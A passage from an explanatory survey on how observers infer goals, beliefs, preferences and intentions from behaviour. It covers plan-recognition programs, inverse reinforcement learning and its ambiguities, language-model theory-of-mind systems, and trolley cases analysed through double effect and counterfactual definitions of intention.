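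Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka conclude that an observer should work out whether behaviour has a goal before asking what the goal is. They use efficiency as the test, and in experiments with more than 140 people, their model's scores closely matched human judgments. The cost-difference formulas omit this step. They divide a total probability of 1 among the listed destinations, even when the person is walking without a destination.

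The formulas also assume that the destination is worth the walk. They compare each route with the lowest-cost one to the same place, so being 40 steps away doesn't make a bakery a less likely destination. If the observer thinks that few people would walk 40 steps for bread, the prior has to include that. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and Tenenbaum (2016) propose that people routinely assume others weigh the rewards of an action against its costs and choose whatever leaves them best off. We can then infer how much someone values a thing from what they give up to get it. A walker who passes one bakery to reach another probably prefers the second one's bread, but if she goes into the first, she may only be saving herself the walk.

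Infants seem to make inferences like this before they can talk. Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that would jump a higher wall to reach one target than to reach the other. Suppose jumping a low wall takes the character 1 unit of effort, a medium wall 3 and a high wall 6. If it jumps the medium wall for one target but refuses the high one, that target is worth between 3 and 6 units of effort to it. If it jumps the low wall for the other target but refuses the medium one, that target is worth between 1 and 3.

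The researchers then let the character choose between the targets with no walls in the way. The infants looked longer when it chose the one it had made less effort to reach, which suggests that they expected it to choose the other. Counting visits couldn't have led them to expect this, because the character had reached both targets equally often. The result was the same with gaps or ramps instead of walls. The infants only needed to know which target was worth more effort to the character, not anything as exact as these ranges.

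An observer can use the same reasoning to learn how an agent feels about side effects. If the walker takes two extra steps to go around a bed of seedlings, she probably minds trampling them more than taking the extra steps. If she walks straight through, she may mind trampling them less than the extra steps, or she may not have seen them.

### When people don't expect the shortest route

Evidence that people expect efficient behaviour doesn't show that existing programs recognise goals as people do. In *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022), Kaminka and colleagues compared several programs with data from an earlier experiment by Berkovitz and Parush. Thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. Each person saw 14 paths, seven to each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

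For each object, people were fastest to recognise the path that stayed farthest from the other object. This was the straight path for one object but the most roundabout path for the other. If people relied on efficiency, they should have recognised the straight paths fastest. They were slowest when the beginning of a path overlapped with a path to the other object.

Kaminka and colleagues ran the programs on a simulation of the same movements and recorded when each one settled on the correct object. Ramírez and Geffner's method, Masters and Sardina's and a third based on similar principles settled at exactly the same points. These points accounted for 39% of the variation in people's response times. That figure overstates the match between the programs and people, because the relationship held for only one of the objects. For the other, the programs settled almost at once whatever the path,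 while people's times varied.

The proposed explanation is that people learned during the experiment which odd paths the arm might take, and used these as a small plan library alongside their expectation of efficiency. Kaminka and colleagues wrote a program that combines the two. For each goal, it gives a score of 1 to any known path that the observed movement follows exactly. If the movement doesn't match a known path, the program constructs a route in which the agent joins that path at the nearest point and then takes the lowest-cost route to the goal. The score is the cost of the lowest-cost route from the start divided by the cost of this constructed route. The program keeps the best score for each goal and rescales the scores into probabilities.

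On the street grid, an observer who knows of no particular paths would score the bakery 4/4 = 1 and the station 4/8 = 0.5, so the probability of the bakery after rescaling is 0.67. If the observer knows that people sometimes walk to the station by going two blocks east, four north and two back west, perhaps to avoid a steep hill, the walker's two steps east match the start of that route. The station then also scores 1, and the probability of the bakery falls to 0.5. The observer has to wait for more evidence, as the people watching the robot arm did when two paths overlapped.

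The new program accounted for 69% of the variation in response times. But its library contained all 14 paths in that test, and Kaminka and colleagues accept that any method with a complete library would probably have done as well. They therefore repeated the test with the observed path removed from the library each time, and the figure rose to 80%. This is better evidence that people combine familiar paths with an expectation of efficiency, but it still comes from 14 paths in a single task. Nobody measured which paths the participants had learned, so the program's library is only a guess at what they knew.

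### Learning a walker's habits

In some recent work, the observer learns how agents behave instead of assuming that they behave efficiently. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or an office to the southeast. She can reach the grocery equally fast by going north first or east first, but she always goes north because she likes walking through the park. If she sets off east, a method that assumes she takes an efficient route gives the two destinations similar probabilities, while an observer who knows her habits will infer that she is probably going to the office.

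GRAIL learns these habits from examples. For each goal, it trains a model to imitate agents that were pursuing that goal. It then checks which model's choices come closest to the observed moves, which doesn't require running a planner. Elhadad and colleagues tested three ways of training the models on a small grid and compared them with GRAQL, a method that learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error.

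When the simulated agents had a habit like the walker's, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly given 20% to 40% of the path, while GRAQL did no better than chance. Results in other tests were more mixed. The table gives average F1 scores for problems with six possible goals. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and mistaken identifications. The "copying" version of GRAIL learns directly from the example moves, and the "adversarial" version trains against a second model that learns to distinguish its behaviour from the examples.

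| Agent's behaviour | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, copying | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wasteful turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wasteful turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Learning from examples helped most when the agents wasted moves in a regular way. When they took the shortest path, the copying version did worse than GRAQL, whose learned model assumes efficient behaviour. But the copying version trained much faster, taking about 5 seconds per goal, compared with about 60 for the adversarial version and 300 for GRAQL.

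Elhadad and colleagues didn't compare GRAIL with Ramírez and Geffner's method or any other method that runs a planner, so these figures don't show which approach is more accurate. The habits were also artificial, and the agents in the tests had the same habits as those in the training examples. A real walker's habits might change with conditions, for example if they avoid the park when it rains.

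GRAIL also requires examples for every goal it might have to recognise. Seven per goal were enough for the copying version on the small grid, but an observer watching a stranger may have none. A planner can still compute the route she would take to a place nobody has seen her visit, provided that she and the observer have the same map.

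## Agents with false beliefs or poor plans

A walker with an old map may take a sensible route to a shop that closed last year. An observer who knows that the shop has closed, and assumes that she knows too, will take her route for a mistake or a trip to somewhere nearby. To work out where she is going, the observer also has to work out what she believes.

### The student and the food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied this problem with a cartoon of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his university, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese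 truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. He walked past the Korean truck, so he was probably hoping for something better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for Lebanese food. He must have thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot.

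An observer who sees him set off can't tell whether he mildly prefers Mexican food and is confident of finding the truck, or strongly prefers it and thinks the truck is unlikely to be there. Suppose the effort of looking behind the building reduces his utility by 2 units. If he values Mexican food 4 units more than Korean, the detour is worthwhile only if he thinks the probability of finding the Mexican truck is above 0.5. If he values it 20 units more, a probability above 0.1 is enough.

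The model that Baker and colleagues tested therefore applies Bayes' rule to each combination of beliefs and desires, not just to each goal. To calculate the likelihood of a path, the model works out what the student can see from each point, how that changes his beliefs, and where a noisy-rational agent with those beliefs and desires would go next.

Sixteen people watched 78 versions of the scene with different layouts, trucks and paths. They rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had originally believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues left out five versions in which no rational agent would have behaved as he did. For the other 73, they compared people's ratings with the full model and three simpler ones:

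| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The cue model links movement towards a truck directly to ratings, without representing the student's mind. It matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did, but it needed ten weights fitted to the data and did much worse on desires. The full model's correlation of 0.91 for desires is less impressive given that most of the variation across the 73 scenes came from differences between seven broad types of scene. Within each type, the model's predictions had no clear relationship to people's ratings.

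The movement-cue model did worse in a second experiment, where people knew which food the student preferred but couldn't see the carts and had to infer where they were from his search. The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the cue model. If we know what someone wants, we can use their behaviour to learn about things that only they can see.

### Giving in to temptation

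Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats each cigarette as an independent, noisy choice will become more and more certain that she prefers to smoke.

Their alternative includes hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the agent would rather have $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

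In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. There was an identical doughnut shop closer to where she started, so she doesn't seem to have wanted doughnuts all along. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the café is worth 20. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps away, the one on her route is four and the café is six. With *k* = 1, and ignoring the effort of walking, her options are worth:

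| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on her route | Café |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 | 20/7 = 2.9 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | – | 10 | 20/3 = 6.7 |

She sets off for the café because it is the best option at the start, but at the door the doughnut is the best option, so she gives in. An observer who knows how impatient she is can infer that she values the meal between 1.75 and 3 times as much as a doughnut. If she valued it less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if she valued it more, she would have kept walking.

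Evans and colleagues call Alice a Naive agent because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Beth, a Sophisticated agent with similar preferences, knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her extra steps would look wasteful to an observer who assumed that she had perfect self-control. Evans and colleagues' program infers an agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and foresight together, without being given the type of agent in advance.

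They then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the agent had accurate information. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people had none of this background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences then ranked above temptation in both the program's results and people's explanations. One person suggested that the agent didn't know about the closer doughnut shop.

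In the third experiment, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14. Both margins include an even split, so the result can't show that most people would infer a preference for the café. But if people had only counted visits, nearly all of them should have chosen the doughnut shop.

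### Planning only part of the way

An agent with perfect self-control may still plan badly because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a maze that contains three gems, some locked doors and keys that work only once. One agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can never reach the gem.

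A person watching can still guess what the agent wanted, but Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula gives the true goal a probability of zero. The formula compares the costs of plans that reach each goal, and no plan that includes the wasted key reaches the blue gem, so the cost is infinite.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the agent plans only part of the way ahead. It considers a limited number of possible positions, heads for a promising one and plans again from there. The limit varies each time it plans, and the search is somewhat random. The agent makes mistakes while planning but carries out its plans reliably.

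Their observer program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps several guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. SIPS extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it or has ended up somewhere the plan didn't cover, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal.

An observer that attributes mistakes to planning interprets backtracking differently. In another maze, the agent picks up one key, walks on and then goes back for a second. A noisy-rational model treats the walk back as a plausible series of slips and still gives the yellow gem the higher probability. SIPS, like the people in the study, switches to the blue gem, which requires the second key. Over ten paths, six of them with poor or failed plans, SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's guesses, compared with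 0.51 for the noisy-rational model. However, only eight people took part in this pilot study.

The researchers also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. They tested two noisy-rational programs. One had an unfair advantage because it was given the agent's whole path beforehand and could concentrate its calculations there.

| Task | Share of path seen | SIPS | Noisy-rational | Noisy-rational with advance access |
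|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 25% | 53% | 33% | 42% |
| Taxi, 3 goals | 75% | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors and keys, 3 goals | 25% | 74% | 33% | 44% |
| Doors and keys, 3 goals | 75% | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 25% | 78% | 42% | 73% |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 75% | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on servers, 20 goals | 25% | 65% | 5% | 94% |
| Attacks on servers, 20 goals | 75% | 87% | 5% | 100% |

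The ordinary noisy-rational program did no better than chance in the maze and the server task because it couldn't finish its calculations. This failure is a good reason to use SIPS, but it isn't evidence that agents make their mistakes while planning. The version with advance access is a better comparison, and it overtook SIPS in all four tasks by the time the programs had seen three-quarters of the path.

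SIPS also had an advantage in these tests because the imperfect agents used the same planning method that SIPS assumes. When five people controlled the agents instead, SIPS ranked the true goal first at the same three-quarter point 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. These results are encouraging because the planner had not been fitted to those people.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

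Evans and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues each chose a particular way for agents to go wrong. The observer's conclusions depend on that choice and on which goals the observer considers. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) ask what behaviour reveals if the observer allows any goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, from the behaviour of an agent trying to maximise its total reward. Ng and Russell describe the set of all reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour would be optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because all actions are then equally good.

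Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the choice of scale for the rewards, but other differences can matter when the environment changes. If a museum gives every visitor £5 at the entrance and takes it back at the exit, a visitor who cares about the £5 will behave just like one who doesn't, because every visit leaves them with the same amount of money. But if the museum opens a garden gate where nobody collects the £5, the visitor who cares about it has a reason to leave that way.

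Mathematicians call rewards that cancel out in this way "potential shaping". For agents much like the noisy-rational one, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an observer who knows the agent's behaviour perfectly in one fixed environment can recover its rewards, except for potential shaping and rewards in situations that never arise. The result requires the observer to know how the agent turns rewards into actions.

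### The agent that wants the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that requirement. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever turns rewards into behaviour, including the agent's biases. The observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

Suppose an observer sees the farmer from the earlier example set traps when he could have laid poison. At least three explanations fit:

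| Explanation | Reward for traps | Reward for poison | How he chooses | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| He prefers traps and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Traps |
| He prefers poison and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Traps |
| He has no preference and sets traps out of habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards | Traps |

The second explanation reverses the sign of every reward and how the farmer responds to them, so the two changes cancel out. This works for any behaviour. It also works with noisy rationality, because exp(*β* × utility) stays the same if *β* and the utility both change sign. The noisy-rational rule avoids the problem only because researchers assume *β* is positive.

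The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the farmer, because a farmhand who accepts the first explanation will buy traps and one who accepts the second will buy poison. A farmhand who can't decide could toss a coin, but he should then expect to lose half as much as he would by choosing wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that this limit is general. If any reward function is possible, then every policy a helper could follow will, under some reward function, do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

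The second explanation is about as simple as the first, despite the natural objection that it is absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing a planner and a reward function takes only a few extra instructions. This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one with a very short name for the right answer, but they argue that it holds in any reasonable language.

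Explaining the farmer's actions by habit may be simpler still, because it only requires describing what he does. A realistic account also has to specify how biased he is in each kind of situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic account longer, partly because people disagree about what counts as rational and nobody has found a simple formula for it. They present this argument as a conjecture, and the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

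Few people would believe that the farmer always does the reverse of what he wants. The smoker is a more familiar example of the same problem. Either she prefers to smoke and does so, or she prefers to quit and is failing to. We may have good reasons to believe one or the other, but they can't come from her smoking alone.

### What could settle it

One option is to assume that people usually try to get what they want. A positive *β* rules out the farmer who minimises his reward, and the models of Alice and the maze agent keep this assumption while allowing for particular mistakes. The observer can still go wrong if the agent makes a mistake that the model doesn't include, because the observer will have to explain it as noise or as a preference, as when an observer who has never heard of temptation watches the smoker.

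Watching an agent in several environments can help resolve the ambiguities that Ng and Russell describe. For example, a visitor's choice of exit after the garden gate opens is evidence of whether they care about the £5. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work on inferring preferences and beliefs. It reports a 2022 proof that observing environments whose actions have sufficiently different consequences can be enough for a learned reward to carry over to new environments, even if the observer never identifies the reward completely.

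A single situation can be especially uninformative when agents respond to one another. A baker who has always charged £2 for a loaf knows that her regular customer will pay £2, but not whether he would pay £3. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes cases in which an observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies can't recover a player's exact reward. It proposes the weaker aim of finding a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses. For the baker, this would mean predicting what the customer will do at other prices without knowing exactly how much he likes bread. The paper finds that seeing only one fixed pair of strategies can make even this weaker aim impossible.

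Observing an agent in more environments can also separate its beliefs from its desires. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent has been playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think the odds favour her. Or she may believe from his confidence that he has the winning cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she could see his cards, her next decision would show which she wanted, as long as she was trying to get it.

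But however many environments the observer sees the farmer in, they can't rule out that he wants the opposite of what his actions suggest. If he learns that he could get a cat and does so, the cat may have the highest reward if he chooses well or the lowest if he chooses badly. His actions no longer fit a habit of always setting traps, but the observer can explain them with a longer list of habits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing an agent in more tasks helps if the agent is rational, but won't necessarily help if it is irrational.

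The observer could ask the farmer. His answer would help with many things that are hard to infer from his traps, such as whether he knows that poison can kill owls. But speaking is another kind of behaviour, and a farmer who always acts against his preferences might also misreport them. To rely on his answer, the observer has to assume that the farmer knows what he wants and is trying to say so. Even sincere answers can be unstable, because people's judgments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

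In practice, people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. They call them "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. Such assumptions would explain why sixteen strangers could agree about a student who wanted a taco, but the agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. Such judgments also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When the evidence hardly distinguishes ignorance, indifference and malice, as with the farmer's poison, a judgment of responsibility may depend on assumptions like these.

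### Language models as observers

Most of the programs described so far choose from a list of goals or beliefs that a researcher supplied. A large language model can generate the list instead. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with inverse planning to answer questions about people in stories. The language model proposes a few things a character might want, believe or have seen, and estimates how likely the character's behaviour would be if each were true. The program discards the least plausible proposals and uses Bayes' rule to combine the rest.

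AutoToM also decides which mental states to consider. It begins with as few as possible and adds more, or looks further back in the story, if it is still too uncertain. It scores each version of its analysis by

$$\text{score} = -\text{uncertainty} - \alpha \times \text{number of mental variables}$$

where α is the penalty for each extra variable. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them for a customer. The question is whether she believes that they are still fresh.

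AutoToM's first analysis leaves out what Kavya does and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The uncertainty is 0.693, the highest possible for two answers, and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so the program adds her goal and action. Someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet probably wouldn't start arranging roses she knew a monkey had chewed.

AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct on five sets of questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63.4% on its own. When researchers chose the mental variables by hand, the average rose to 82.7%, so choosing them automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. The advantage over GPT-4o was small on one set of short, open-ended stories (86.9% against 82.4%) and large on a set with very long descriptions (75.5% against 44.0%). Newer language models might benefit less from AutoToM, so the gap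 may be different for current systems.

Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant explanations, omits relevant mental states or misestimates the likelihood of similar explanations. It can therefore leave out the right goal, as a programmer can when listing goals by hand, but it can also propose explanations that nobody supplied.

Other systems keep the list of goals and use a language model mainly to replace the planner. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something without knowing the intended design. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible design and compares these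 predictions with what the person has done, so the robot doesn't need to calculate an optimal plan for every design. The robot also uses what the person says.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies here. Kavya's behaviour would also fit a florist who knew about the damage and wanted to ruin the bouquet, but planned so badly that she always tried to make bouquets beautiful. A language model will presumably rate that explanation as very unlikely, because it has learned from human writing in which people mostly try to get what they want. Its estimates probably contain many of the assumptions that people share, including ones that vary between cultures. Good scores on stories like Kavya's show that a system can reproduce the question-writers' interpretation, but predicting what a real florist would do next would be a stronger test.

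## The trolley problem: which effects were intended

An observer can know exactly what an agent wanted and still not know which effects of its action the agent intended. Philosophers often use trolley cases to discuss this, which Judith Jarvis Thomson developed from examples in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967).

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people who can't get off the track. In the lever case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man instead. In the footbridge case, there is no side track. The bystander stands next to a large man on a bridge over the track, and if she pushes him off, his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. Many people think she may pull the lever but shouldn't push the man.

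Whether she pulls the lever or pushes the man, her goal is to save the five, and she knows that one man will die. If each death has a utility of −1, each of these actions is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth −5. Anyone who thinks only one of the two is acceptable has to find a difference between them other than utility.

### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces this idea to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence, as long as he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In a well-known version from 1949, Joseph Mangan sets four conditions for an action with a good and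 a bad effect:

- The action itself is good, or at least neutral.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Pulling the lever meets these conditions if saving five lives is important enough to justify one death. The rescue would work just as well if the man on the side track weren't there. On the footbridge, the rescue depends on the trolley hitting the man, so pushing him seems to fail the second and third conditions.

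The doctrine doesn't excuse every harm that an agent foresees without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor can't justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that she only meant to relieve the pain. Plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible, so the bystander should shout a warning to the man on the side track if she can.

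Deciding what counts as the means is a harder problem. The bystander on the footbridge needs something heavy in front of the trolley, but she doesn't need the man to die, and she would be glad if he got up unhurt after stopping it. She could therefore describe his death as a side effect of using his body to stop the trolley. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death is so close to the means that it seems odd to say she didn't intend it. They haven't agreed on a solution.

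### A definition using counterfactuals

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to a given effect. They begin with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that say how each depends on the others. For the lever case, *A* is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if she doesn't. *O*₁ is 1 if the five die, and *O*₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies. The equations are

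$$O_1 = 1 - A \qquad O_2 = A$$

To ask what would happen if the man died no matter what she did, the observer replaces the second equation with *O*₂ = 1 and leaves the first unchanged.

The agent also has a utility for every possible combination of values. If each death counts as −1, the utility is −5*O*₁ − *O*₂. The definition uses expected utility when the agent is uncertain about the situation, but the bystander is certain, so we can leave the probabilities out.

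The first part of the definition covers act intention. An agent intends an action if it takes the action, has at least one alternative and expects no alternative to turn out better. A person having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so he doesn't intend his movements. Someone who obeys a gunman intends to obey if the model includes the option of refusing and being shot, but not if obeying is the only action in the model.

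The second part identifies the variables that an agent intends to affect. Let *a* be the action and *R* a set of alternatives to compare it with. The observer looks for a set of variables *V* that meets two conditions:

1. Some alternative in *R* would have been at least as good as *a* if it had left the variables in *V* as *a* leaves them:

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in R} EU(a' \text{ with } V \text{ as } a \text{ leaves it})$$

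2. No smaller set contained in *V* meets the first condition.

The agent intends to affect every variable in such a set. The idea is that if it could have had those effects without doing *a*, it would have had no reason left to do *a*.

Under the third part, to intend an outcome, the agent must intend to affect the variable, think the outcome possible, and expect no other possible value of that variable to be better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the need for this with a surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, after which the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but the outcome he intended was a cure.

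### Testing the effects of the lever

The only alternative to pulling the lever is doing nothing, so the observer needs to compare these cases:

| What happens | Utility |
|---|---:|
| She pulls the lever | −1 |
| She does nothing | −5 |
| She does nothing, but the man dies anyway | −6 |
| She does nothing, but the five survive anyway | 0 |
| She does nothing, but the man dies and the five survive anyway | −1 |

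If the man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6 and she would still pull the lever, so his death doesn't explain her choice. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and she would leave the lever alone, so she intends to save them.

The last row shows why the second condition is necessary. Doing nothing is as good as pulling the lever if both effects happen anyway, so the two variables together meet the first condition. But the survival of the five meets that condition on its own, so the man's death is redundant and she doesn't intend it.

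Sometimes the observer has to consider two effects together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a variant in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. Pulling the lever is still worth −1, but doing nothing is now worth −15. If the man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6, and she would still pull the lever to save the five. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would be worth −10, and she would still pull it to stop the bombing. Neither effect meets the first condition alone, but together they do, because if both were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would also be worth −1. She therefore intends both to save the five and to kill the man.

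### Testing the push

Suppose the footbridge model has one variable for the man's death, and his death stops the trolley. If he were going to die in front of the trolley anyway, the bystander could do nothing and the five would still survive. Doing nothing would then have a utility of −1, the same as pushing him, and it would be strictly better if pushing took any effort. A tie is enough to satisfy the condition for intention, so she intends his death.

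Suppose the model has one variable for whether the trolley hits him and another for whether he dies. The hit causes his death and stops the trolley, but his death doesn't stop it. If he were going to die anyway without being in the trolley's path, perhaps of a heart attack on the bridge, doing nothing would leave six people dead.

| What happens | One variable: death stops the trolley | Two variables: the hit stops it |
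|---|---:|---:|
| She pushes him | −1 | −1 |
| She does nothing | −5 | −5 |
| She does nothing, but he dies anyway | −1 | −6 |
| She does nothing, but the trolley hits him anyway | – | −1 |
| She does nothing, but the five survive anyway | 0 | 0 |

In the second model, she intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend him to die. The events on the footbridge are the same in both models, which differ only in the variables the observer chose. This is the problem of closeness again, and here the disagreement is about which variables to use.

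Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same ambiguity in another of Thomson's cases, the loop. The side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the man and stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable for the man being hit and killed if the agent can't imagine one happening without the other. That seems right in most cases, but it gives a bystander who can imagine the man surviving a better excuse than one who can't.

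People judge pulling the lever less permissible on the loop than on an ordinary side track, which fits the doctrine of double effect if intending to hit the man counts as intending harm. However, *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Trolley Problem* (Kaufman, 2016) reports that many moral philosophers think the loop decisively refutes the doctrine as an explanation of our intuitions. The doctrine's account of this difference and the philosophers' objection could both be right if people find pulling the lever on the loop worse but still acceptable. The distinction between means and side effects would then influence their judgments without determining them.

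The philosopher Warren Quinn avoids the choice of variables by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves her purpose. The bystander does this when she pushes the man, whether or not she intends his death, but not when she diverts the trolley onto the ordinary side track. Quinn thinks harm of this kind needs a stronger justification, but he doesn't claim it is always wrong.

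Quinn's version also applies to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades, because the soldier deliberately uses his own body as a shield, just as the bystander uses the man's. Defenders of double effect usually explain the soldier's heroism by saying he only foresees his death. On Quinn's version, they need another explanation, perhaps that the soldier is sacrificing himself and not someone else.

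### Which alternatives to compare

With only two options, the observer can compare the action only with the other option, but with three or more, the result can depend on the comparison set *R*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of an agent who can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George without ruining them, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, ruined shoes at −10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. Saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5 to him and saving George is worth 9, so he saves George.

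If the observer compares saving George only with doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but not to protect his own shoes, which would have been fine either way. If the observer also compares it with saving Tom and Jim, protecting the shoes helps explain the agent's choice. Had the shoes been safe in any case, saving Tom and Jim would have had a utility of 19, and the agent would have saved them instead.

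Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including whatever society regards as the moral choice. This gives a sensible answer about the shoes, but the observer then needs a view on what the agent should have done before working out what he intended. Two observers who agree about his beliefs and utilities could disagree about his intentions because their moral views differ.

### Inferring an intention from the choice

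So far, the observer has known what the agent values. In practice, the observer may have to infer it from behaviour, which is difficult when two effects always happen together. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts a coin in a coffee machine. She gets coffee and becomes poorer, but presumably she isn't aiming for the second effect. Compagno proposes controlling for some of an action's effects to find out which ones the agent intends. For instance, if she stops putting coins in the machine when somebody offers her free coffee, she was probably paying to get coffee, not to get rid of her change.

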